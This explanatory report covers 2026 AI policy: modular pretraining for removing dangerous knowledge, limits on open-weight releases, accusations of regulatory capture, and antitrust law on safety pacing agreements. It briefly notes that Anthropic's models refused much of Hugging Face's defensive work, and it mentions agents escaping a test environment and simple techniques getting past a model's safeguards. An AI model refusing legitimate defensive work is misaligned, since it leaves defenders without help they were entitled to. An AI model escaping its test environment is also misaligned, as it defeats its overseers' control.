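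Filtering also takes knowledge away from legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with the sensitive material and another without it, but training a frontier model twice would be extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a project by AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a way to get both versions from a single training run.

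A method called GRAM adds a small removable module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology, for example, GRAM updates the virology module more often than the general weights, and sometimes does not update the general weights at all. Most of the specialist knowledge therefore ends up in the module. The developer could delete that module before publishing the weights and keep a complete version for approved laboratories to use through a closed service.

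Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. In a model with 800 million weights, they put virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code in separate modules. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject almost as well as never training the model on that subject, and further training restored little of it. The same further training almost completely defeated MaxEnt, a method that tries to remove knowledge from a model after it has been trained.

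GRAM may also work better than filtering when data is badly labelled. Filtering depends on knowing which texts are dangerous, and a developer that trains on trillions of words will miss some. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training data, GRAM isolated the sensitive subjects better than filtering did.

It is not yet clear that GRAM would make a frontier model safe to publish. The largest model in the experiments was far smaller than the leading open-weight models, and the researchers had not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions. They mainly measured how well a model predicted text about a subject, which is not the same as how much it would help an attacker. They also caution that larger models were still better in absolute terms than smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to have lost. GRAM has not been used in any of Anthropic's products,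 and the company says it is "not sure it ever will be".

Both methods will probably work better for biology than for hacking. Much dangerous biological knowledge is in specialist texts that a general-purpose model doesn't need. Hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming and reasoning skills, which developers want their models to have. A model trained without hacking manuals might still work out an attack if it was good enough at understanding code.

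### Which limits does the evidence support?

The evidence supports limits on particular dangerous capabilities, and most open-weight models need none.

There is a reasonable case for temporarily delaying the release of a model's weights when the model is clearly better at cyberattacks than any model already public. Defenders would need access to an equally capable closed model during the delay. They could not make full use of that time if the closed model refused to help them, as Anthropic's models refused much of Hugging Face's work. The case for delay is weak for a model no better than GLM-5.3, because releasing it would add little risk.

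Biology could justify a longer limit because defence is slow. If tests show that a model would substantially help someone create a pandemic, its developer should not publish the weights until it has removed that ability and testers have tried to restore it. The evidence does not show that today's open-weight models give that much help, so for now it supports testing the most capable ones rather than a general ban.

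Neither limit depends on who the developer is. Neither Anthropic nor Z.ai could recall weights after publishing them, and Amodei himself writes of the risks from open-weight models that "it does not matter whether they come from China or anywhere else". A careful developer can make a release safer by filtering its training data, but testers can check the result in the model. Good intentions are not enough, since Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety tests and Anthropic still found that fairly simple techniques could get past the model's safeguards.

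Whether a developer may publish a model should therefore depend on whether the model passes, not on the developer's reputation. This limit would still restrict Z.ai more than Anthropic, because Z.ai publishes its leading models and Anthropic does not.

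## Are the safety warnings a way of keeping competitors out?

A rule that applies to every developer can still help one of them, as a release test would help Anthropic against Z.ai. Some critics believe the warnings are meant to bring about rules like this. One of them, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, accuses Anthropic of frightening the public so that the government will write rules that burden its competitors. Economists have studied this behaviour in other industries for more than fifty years, and their work suggests ways to check the accusation without knowing anyone's private motives.

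### Stigler, and the bootleggers and Baptists

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself, and that the rules operate "primarily for its benefit". He was disputing the common view that governments regulate industries to protect the public.

Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to use it to keep new companies out. Cash from the government would be less useful, because new companies would enter the industry and claim a share. American oil refiners, for example, benefited from import quotas that raised consumers' costs by $5 billion a year or more. By Stigler's account, $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners, but they would have had to share it with every new refinery. He also pointed out that the board regulating American airlines had not allowed any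 new airline onto the main routes since the board was created in 1938.

Stigler "overclaims", according to an anniversary essay in ProMarket. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's milder view that a rule can improve health or safety overall and still favour big companies. For example, large firms cope with the expense of drug approval much better than small innovators do, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market.

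Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) described how sincere and self-interested people come to support the same rule. Yandle had reviewed proposed federal regulations and was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose expensive ones. Some even feared he would get rid of them. His example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal alcohol when legal sellers had to close. Yandle thought such alliances were most successful when the public had a serious concern, such as the harm done by alcohol.

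Yandle later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, but many people have applied it since. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The theory does not require anyone to lie. One company could employ both Baptists and bootleggers, since its researchers may fear a catastrophe while its sales staff look forward to having fewer competitors.

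### Rules that exclude without naming anyone

A rule can hurt particular companies without naming them. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. Stigler explained that a truck serving two stations was competing with the train. An ordinary weight limit could be presented as a way to protect the roads, but this one could not, because a truck does no more damage to a road by stopping at a second station. Across 48 states, Stigler found that limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned more of them, and also where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, since trucks competed less well on long routes.

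Safety rules can exclude small companies less obviously, by imposing the same fixed cost on everyone. Suppose, with invented figures, that every AI developer must pay $5 million a year for a safety audit. A company with $47 billion in annual revenue would spend about 0.01% of it on the audit. A company with $500 million would spend 1%, and a start-up with $10 million would spend half. The audit would probably put only the start-up out of business.

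Delay also costs small companies more. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic, reports that in August 2026 Sacks called Amodei's plan for pre-release testing a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for licences. If the start-up spends $2 million a month and waits three months for a test, it will spend $6 million before it can sell anything, which is more than the audit costs. An established developer could keep selling its previous model while it waited.

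An exemption for small companies removes most of this burden. Under the size limits that Anthropic proposed in June, the start-up would pay nothing. The burden would be heaviest for a challenger just above the limit, which would spend about 94 times as large a share of its revenue on the audit as the biggest company would. The exemption fits Stigler's observation that politics often favours small firms. For example, the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, while the largest received 3.8%.

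Start-ups could still suffer indirectly, because many build products on open-weight models. If the developers of those models could not pass the test, the start-ups would lose a cheap supplier.

### What researchers have found in AI policy

A rule can burden smaller companies without being regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as captured only if it harms the public interest and came about through industry influence. By that definition, requiring an expensive test that prevented a catastrophe would not be capture, even if small companies found the test harder to pay for.

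Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and advocacy groups, most of them American. They asked what AI companies wanted from policy and how the companies tried to get it. The most common answer to the second question, given in 15 interviews, was that companies influence which problems policymakers discuss and how they think about those problems. Direct lobbying came up in 13 interviews.

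Most of the experts feared that the industry would obtain weak rules or none, the opposite of what Sacks describes, though most did not think it had already captured American AI policy. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said developers had not yet turned AI into a successful business. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars.

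A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want the law to require whatever the company already did. Such a law would cost it little and force its competitors to catch up. This could be why Anthropic, which has adopted embedded evaluators, has asked governments to require them of its rivals. But it could equally have asked because it thinks they are a good safety practice and wants others to follow it.

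Wei and colleagues did not interview anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time, and they collected opinions about influence without measuring its effects. The interviews are also old, and some AI developers now clearly have successful businesses to protect.

For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 ways in which companies can capture regulation and searched 100 news articles for them, 75 of which came from Reuters. The articles appeared around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, according to a summary by the AI Accountability Lab, where the project was based. The researchers found 249 instances, which companies and governments most often justified by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, or that the national interest is at stake.

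These are mostly arguments for fewer rules, and Sacks himself uses some of them. In August he said that testing would slow American developers "horribly" and that China would win. The findings therefore support the experts in Wei and colleagues' study, who worried mainly about weak regulation. But a search of news articles can find only what journalists chose to report, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. An argument against regulation can also be correct regardless of who makes it.

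*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), by the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson, gives the best theoretical support for Sacks's position. Rules for a particular technology can greatly benefit a few well-organised companies while each member of the public loses only a little, so the companies have much more reason to lobby than the public has to resist. Dickinson would rely mainly on general laws about injury, fraud and contracts, which do not favour one technology's leading firms. But these laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed, which may be adequate for a faulty lift but not for a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

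### Sacks's charges and the companies' replies

On a podcast in May 2025, quoted by Freedom Bunker, Sacks called the loss of human control and widespread unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", but said there was no evidence to justify so much alarm. In October he went further, accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging start-ups.

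That month, Amodei replied in a public statement that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He added that the California transparency law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. His reply is convincing for start-ups that use Claude, but less so for companies that train competing models, since they are rivals and not customers.

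After Amodei's first pacing essay in September 2026, Sacks made a different argument. In a 13 September post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes at length, he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He wrote that their companies had a duopoly at the frontier, so they did not need anyone's permission, an exemption from competition law, or evaluators to police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier". He also thought slowing down was good business, because customers want predictable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to lawsuits. If they would not slow down without their preferred regulation, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture."

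OpenAI and Anthropic then did some of what Sacks asked, without waiting for a new law. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models later that month and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed training its next model in November. By Sacks's standard this counts in their favour, although both also kept releasing new models.

Sacks's standard is too strict, though. A company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone, because a less careful rival could overtake it. Sacks is right that two companies far ahead of everyone else could slow down together with less risk of being overtaken, but they would first need to know that competition law allowed it.

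Both companies have a lot to protect. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and by then cheaper open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were only months behind. Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, told Tom's Hardware that "they don't have huge moats," meaning that little stops their customers from switching. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, called it "very suspicious timing" to ask for pacing just as Chinese models were undercutting American ones on price.

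The timing also fits the companies' own explanation, since Claude Mythos Preview and the attack on Hugging Face gave them new reasons for alarm in the same few months that Kimi K3 began competing with them. Loke herself thinks that the companies have both "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety".

The critics also disagree about how much protection the companies need. Sacks wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic claimed to be pulling further ahead, in which case they would have little need for rules that held rivals back. Erick Erickson argued in a Townhall column that open models would catch up unless Washington prevented it, which would give the companies a much stronger motive to seek such rules. He added that neither company had ever made an annual profit, whereas Meta, whose open models compete with theirs, earned more than $60 billion last year. He also said that Claude had written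 almost the whole column, so its figures need checking.

In a column, Erickson points out that audits are a fixed cost, which a large company can easily absorb, while legal liability grows with what a product does. Amodei's September essay did not mention liability, and Erickson took the omission as a sign of self-interest. Amodei partly answered this point in November, when he published principles that would leave companies open to lawsuits even if they complied with the rules.

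### What the critics gain

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, whose company supplies chips to both OpenAI and Anthropic, has offered two commercial explanations for the warnings. In July 2026 he said that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage", according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*. In September he said that people were talking about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. Under the second explanation, the warnings are advertising. That would be a reason to distrust them, but advertising does not keep competitors out of a market.

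Huang has a commercial interest too. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also "genuinely a techno-optimist". Amodei deserves the same reading of his motives, since people can profit from opinions they really hold.

Other critics would benefit from lighter rules. Meta has published many open-weight models, a kind of model that a release test might block. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in start-ups, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has large investments in AI companies. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of regulatory capture because those accusations seem to serve the accuser's interests. Their examples include statements by Andreessen Horowitz and by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

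An industry can capture policy by weakening rules as well as by strengthening them. If Nvidia, Meta and investors persuaded a government to drop a safety test that the public needed, that would fit Wei and colleagues' definition of capture as well as a needless test that ruined start-ups would.

### Telling capture from a sincere warning

Since almost everyone in the dispute has money at stake, an outsider needs other ways to judge what a company or critic says. Four questions are useful:

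- Would the proposed rule bind its proposer?
- Did the proposer hold the same view before it was profitable?
- Does its lobbying match its public statements?
- Do people with nothing to gain agree?

Most of the safety rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed would bind them too. This is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems, because the airlines Stigler described also had to obey their regulator, yet they gained from having fewer competitors. Tighter chip controls and action against distillation would hold back Anthropic's rivals while placing little burden on Anthropic, so these proposals need better evidence than its others. Nvidia's opposition to chip controls raises the same problem, since Nvidia would collect the revenue from the extra sales while everyone shared the risk.

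Anthropic and OpenAI do well on the second question when it is applied to their general fears. Amodei co-wrote a paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016, and OpenAI warned of a dangerous race in 2018. Both warnings came years before the launch of Claude or ChatGPT, so the fears cannot have begun as a plan to protect either product. The companies' demands are more recent, and Anthropic did not ask for a power to block models until June 2026, when it already had a large business to protect. The question is less useful for judging Huang, because Nvidia was selling chips to AI developers before AI regulation became a political issue.

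Lobbying is harder to check because much of it is private. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry organisations had hired 85% of them. They also note that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

OpenAI has both supported and opposed regulation. In 2023, while Altman was calling for regulation, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes, arguing that Congress should decide such rules. Greg Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's 2026 call for limits on superintelligence, but he has also joined Andreessen Horowitz and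 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg in backing political spending on "industry-friendly policies". Birhane and colleagues put that spending at tens of millions of dollars.

According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI joined Anthropic in July 2026 in warning American policymakers about the dangers of powerful Chinese open-weight models. That same month, it signed the letter against restricting open weights. A company can consistently believe that a model is dangerous and that banning it would be a mistake, but these actions do not look like a determined campaign to shut out open rivals. OpenAI had also lobbied to weaken regulation, which a company hoping to use heavy regulation to exclude competitors would be unlikely to do.

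Anthropic has been more consistent. It asked for changes to SB 1047 that reduced the state's power to act before harm occurred, but then told California's governor that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. But a company that wanted strict rules to hurt its rivals would also ask for them in public and in private, so this consistency does not rule out regulatory capture.

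Anthropic also has unusual influence over what officials know. *How Anthropic Courted Trump* (2026), by the newsletter writer Alberto, argues that the company's most persuasive lobbying tool was Mythos. Alberto cites a New York Times report that the Trump administration briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for a formal review of new models, and he infers that most other developers heard nothing. If he is right, the leading companies could comment on a rule before their competitors knew about it. But if Anthropic was trying to capture policy, it had little success. The administration made the review voluntary, and weeks later the government restricted Anthropic's models.

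Opponents of regulation mostly lobby for what they recommend in public. Their trade associations generally oppose any rules on general-purpose AI, according to Wei and colleagues. Their consistency is no better evidence of sincerity than Anthropic's is, because lighter rules would also make them money.

Agreement from people with nothing to gain is the best evidence, but there are few such people. Even university researchers may depend on the industry, and its influence over academic work came up in ten of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews. Von Thun's view is useful because he is wary of the companies' power. He told Tom's Hardware that many views about AI safety were "very genuinely held", but he also warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

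Jacob Coxon's independence is harder to judge. He resigned as an Anthropic researcher in September 2026, warned that AI could soon destroy humanity, and insisted that this was "not a marketing stunt". Townhall's column points out that he had once accepted a scholarship from a foundation belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. The scholarship and his former job mean that he was not a complete outsider, but the scholarship is not evidence that anyone told him what to say.

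Outsiders have confirmed the companies' narrow warnings much better than their broad ones. Government testers in Britain and the United States have measured for themselves how well recent models carry out cyberattacks. Nobody has a comparable test for the claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and experts with no money at stake disagree about it.

The safety warnings probably reflect mixed motives rather than a deliberate scheme to keep competitors out. Anthropic's leaders seem to believe what they say about danger, and some of the policies they favour would also make their company richer. OpenAI has often lobbied for lighter rules than its warnings suggest are needed.

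### Why a motive doesn't settle whether a warning is true

Even if a company admitted that its warning was self-interested, the warning could still be true, though it would be less informative. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. An unbiased tester would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so its warning would raise the official's estimate to 69% (0.18 ÷ 0.26). A company that profits from alarm might warn about 90% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones, so its warning would raise the estimate only to 27% (0.18 ÷ 0.66).

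If the company warned about every model, a warning would not change the estimated 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A warning would lower that estimate only if the company were more likely to warn about a safe model than about a dangerous one.

The same reasoning applies to reassurance. Suppose a chip company calls 90% of safe models safe, but also 70% of dangerous ones. If it calls a model safe, the official's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous would fall only from 20% to about 16%.

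A company's motives matter less when others can check its evidence. If Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview has found a flaw in a browser, the browser's developer can confirm the flaw, whatever Anthropic gains by reporting it. Accepting a forecast of catastrophe requires much more trust in the company making it, so a commercial motive is a stronger reason for doubt.

Motives matter most in the choice of a remedy. A company can describe a real danger accurately and then recommend the solution that suits it best. The bootleggers could make money on Sundays only if people kept drinking, so their profits showed that the law was not working very well, though not whether alcohol was harmful. An AI rule could fail in the same way if it drove customers from a rival's model to an equally dangerous one made by the company that proposed the rule. That company would profit, and the public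 would be no safer.

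## Does competition law let rivals limit development for the sake of safety?

David Sacks told Amodei and Altman that they could slow down without an exemption from competition law. That is true if each company decides for itself. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to slow down together, they might break the Sherman Act, the main American law against restraints on competition, even if they were sincere and the danger was real. They have much more freedom to ask the government to pass a law slowing everyone down.

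### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that this can't be taken literally, because every contract restrains someone. For example, a farmer who promises a whole crop to one buyer can't sell it to another. Courts therefore forbid only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways.

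Courts treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, or in themselves, because they are so plainly harmful to competition that there is no need to study the industry. Price fixing is the standard example, and an agreement between competitors to limit output usually counts too. Courts judge most other agreements case by case under the "rule of reason", considering the business, the history of the restraint and the reasons for it.

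Under the rule of reason, a court asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether it is good for the country. In an English case of 1711, for example, the seller of a bakery had promised not to compete with the buyer in the same area for a limited time. The court upheld the promise, and the US Supreme Court later explained that such promises make businesses easier to sell and so encourage people to start them.

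Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company that independently holds back its own product does not violate it. Section 2, which forbids monopolisation, can apply to a company acting alone.

### Why danger to the public is no defence

In its code of ethics, the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its 69,000 members to quote a price until a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued in 1972, the society replied that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, inferior work and so endanger the public. The Supreme Court held that the trial court, which had not examined whether the claim was true, did not need to.

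The justices reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a court could not ask whether competition was good or bad for a particular industry. They called the society's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The fact that engineers' mistakes can kill people did not justify an exception, because cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can also cause serious harm, and exempting every dangerous product would amount to repealing the Act. An industry that wants an exemption has to ask Congress, which has granted limited ones to insurers and farmers' cooperatives, among others.

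The case for a pacing agreement resembles the engineers' defence because it holds that competition makes developers skimp on safety. Several economic models of AI races support that claim, but proving it in court would probably not help the companies.

They could argue that AI is different because most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be customers, whereas the justices assumed that customers who can choose between rivals get better safety as well as lower prices. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, and the Court made no exception for that risk. The argument is a better reason for Congress to change the law than for a judge to depart from it.

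The decision still allows some safety work. The justices accepted that an individual engineer could refuse to discuss price. They also noted that courts had upheld some safety restrictions on how products are sold, provided the restrictions did not harm competition.

### Asking the government for the same restriction

The rule for lobbying comes from a fight between railways and truckers like the one Stigler studied. In the 1950s a group of eastern railways hired a public relations firm to turn voters and politicians against long-distance trucking. The firm disguised much of its material as the opinions of independent people and civic groups. The railways also persuaded Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. Forty-one truck operators and their trade association sued.

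The railways won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961). The justices held that competitors may jointly ask for a law that restrains trade, even if they want it to destroy a rival. They reasoned that banning such requests under the Sherman Act would keep the government from learning what citizens wanted and might conflict with the constitutional right to petition. This protection, called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine after this case and a second one from 1965, does not cover a sham, such as a campaign that uses the legal process to harass a competitor without seeking a government decision.

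OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore jointly ask Congress to require pre-release testing, even if they expect the tests to keep Z.ai's models off the American market. They could not safely agree between themselves to keep those models out. In the engineers' case, Congress had lawfully told federal agencies to choose engineers by much the same method as the society's code, but the engineers could not agree among themselves to impose that method on every other customer.

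The doctrine does not address whether the resulting law is good. It protects a company seeking regulatory capture as fully as one giving a sincere warning.

### Four kinds of cooperation

**Sharing safety findings** carries the least antitrust risk. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) says that a 2015 statute already exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats for cybersecurity purposes. Findings about a model's other dangers may fall outside that exemption, but sharing them would usually do little harm to competition. The risk is greater if companies also share their release plans. For example, OpenAI could help Anthropic repair its test environment by explaining how OpenAI's own agents had escaped from one. But if OpenAI added that the repairs would delay its next model until March, Anthropic could relax its own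 schedule.

**Agreeing on common tests** is usually lawful too, and a court would probably judge it under the rule of reason. The main danger is that the companies choose tests that suit themselves. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold influences whether a competitor's model can pass it. The companies would face less legal risk if they let smaller developers take part and left each developer to decide what to do with its results. An agreement not to release any model that fails is closer to a limit on output.

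**Agreeing on a slower pace** carries the most legal risk of the four. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a restriction on output and find it illegal *per se*. A court might instead fully assess a narrower agreement, such as a short pause after a test reveals a dangerous ability, under the rule of reason. Even then, the companies would have to show that the pause helped competition, because the engineers' case probably rules out a defence based on preventing a catastrophe.

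Courts sometimes tolerate limits on output in industries that cannot work without them. College football teams, for example, have to agree on rules and schedules to play one another. Yet in *NCAA v. Board of Regents of Univ. of Okla.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the colleges' joint limit on televised games because it harmed competition. The Court added that competitors cannot excuse a bare limit on output by showing that they lack market power. AI developers would have a weaker case than the colleges did, since each can produce a model without its rivals' help.

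**Refusing to supply a rival** is generally lawful if one company does it alone, as Anthropic did when it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025. American courts rarely force even a monopolist to deal with its competitors. A joint refusal is much riskier, because the *Noerr* decision lists boycotts among the agreements that normally violate the Sherman Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each ban a company that distils their models, but agreeing to ban it could lead to a lawsuit.

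Aicentral cites an April article in ProMarket arguing that Project Glasswing could violate Section 1 because its members had exclusive access to Claude Mythos Preview. That case seems hard to win unless the members also agreed with each other to keep others out. A supplier may normally choose its customers, and Anthropic gave a specific security reason for its choice.

The delays of 2026 are therefore easy to defend if each company decided on its own. Anthropic could postpone training and OpenAI could shelve a model without any exemption. But a company that wants to wait only if its rivals also wait needs some kind of understanding with them, which creates the legal risk.

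### How European law differs

European Union law is in one way even less favorable to pacing. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's main rule against anticompetitive agreements, expressly lists agreements that "limit or control" technical development among those it prohibits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

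European law also gives companies a defence that American courts do not. An agreement that restricts competition is still lawful if it meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- The restriction is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
- The agreement does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

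Developers could argue that safer models are a form of progress and benefit users. They would struggle to show that a slowdown was indispensable if each could do the safety work alone, or if a less restrictive agreement would achieve as much. An agreement covering every leading developer might also fail the last condition. European law is also stricter on refusals to supply and more readily requires a dominant company to deal with a rival.

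### The request for a waiver

Amodei recognised the legal problem in his September essay. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he wanted the American government to mediate safety talks between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". AI companies may have asked for more than a narrow waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

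Current and former antitrust officials were sceptical of an exemption for cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needed no exemption because the law did not forbid it. In their Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed the request as "a ruse".

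The critics who call the plan a cartel have a point. If the leading developers slowed down together, their customers might pay the same price for models that improved less. But a cartel does not necessarily protect its members from outsiders, who could catch up while the members slowed down. The leaders would be protected only if some other rule restricted outsiders, which is why Ferguson objected to combining regulation with an exemption.

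Kanter's answer is convincing for shared findings and common tests, but it does not settle whether rivals may agree to slow development. Felstead points out that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which encourages joint research, expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. He suggests that Congress amend it to allow temporary restrictions linked to specific dangers, with a transparent review. That would be far narrower than a general exemption, though someone would still have to decide which dangers were real.

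Most lawyers who commented in 2026 preferred agency guidance to an antitrust exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked unnamed experts whether safety cooperation needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption, and many thought guidance would help. One warned that industries had often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a Law360 article, the lawyer Evan Miller (2026) likewise argued that developers already had more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggested.

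Legal commentary advises companies to keep joint work narrow. Holland & Knight contrast a collective promise to slow down with an agreement to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. Mondaq's article recommends that companies limit the commercially sensitive information they exchange, make their own decisions, and check whether the arrangement would exclude anyone.

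The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, leaving AI companies with little official guidance. The agencies began seeking comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance in the autumn, and the head of its antitrust division, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Companies can also ask the department for a "business review", in which it says how it would regard a specific proposal.

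Neither guidance nor a favourable review would stop a private customer from suing. Complete protection would generally require an Act of Congress, and Congress does not appear to have passed one as of December 2026.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs accept that AI should slow down but object to doing so through a private agreement.

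The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' endorsements as acceptance. This argument looks weak, because the essay set no common speed limit or date for them to accept, and much of it asked for government action, a kind of request that the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects. The developers also kept releasing more capable models. The plaintiffs have better evidence in a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The importance of that statement depends on whether they were working on safety methods or on their development schedules.

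Even a doubtful claim can discourage cooperation, because the plaintiffs are seeking three times their losses. If, hypothetically, 20 million subscribers each lost $2 a month for six months, their losses would be $240 million, and the companies would owe $720 million if the claim succeeded. No court appears to have ruled on the merits by December 2026.

### What the FTC is investigating

The FTC inquiry that became public on 30 September concerns consumer protection, not competition. The agency is examining possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, distinguishes it from a 2024 FTC inquiry into competition, which examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships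 with Anthropic.

The new inquiry could still test the companies' claims about safety. In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Investigators could therefore compare what each company told its customers about safety with its own records. A company that had exaggerated how careful it was might face a penalty for deception, whether or not its rivals were safer.

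## Which rules could reduce the danger without protecting incumbents?

Rivals who agree to slow down may break competition law, but a legislature can impose the same limit on all of them without trusting any company's account of its own safety. It must still decide which developers the limit covers, and a poor choice can miss a dangerous newcomer or put most of the burden on a harmless one.

### Thresholds in the laws already passed

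California passed the first of three similar American state laws in September 2025. The law covers only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). A covered developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model above the compute line, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, such as expert help with biological weapons or a model escaping control. It must also regularly send the state a summary of any such assessment of models it uses internally. A smaller developer above the compute line only has to publish basic facts about a new model, report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers. The clause setting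 fines of up to $1 million per violation names only large developers.

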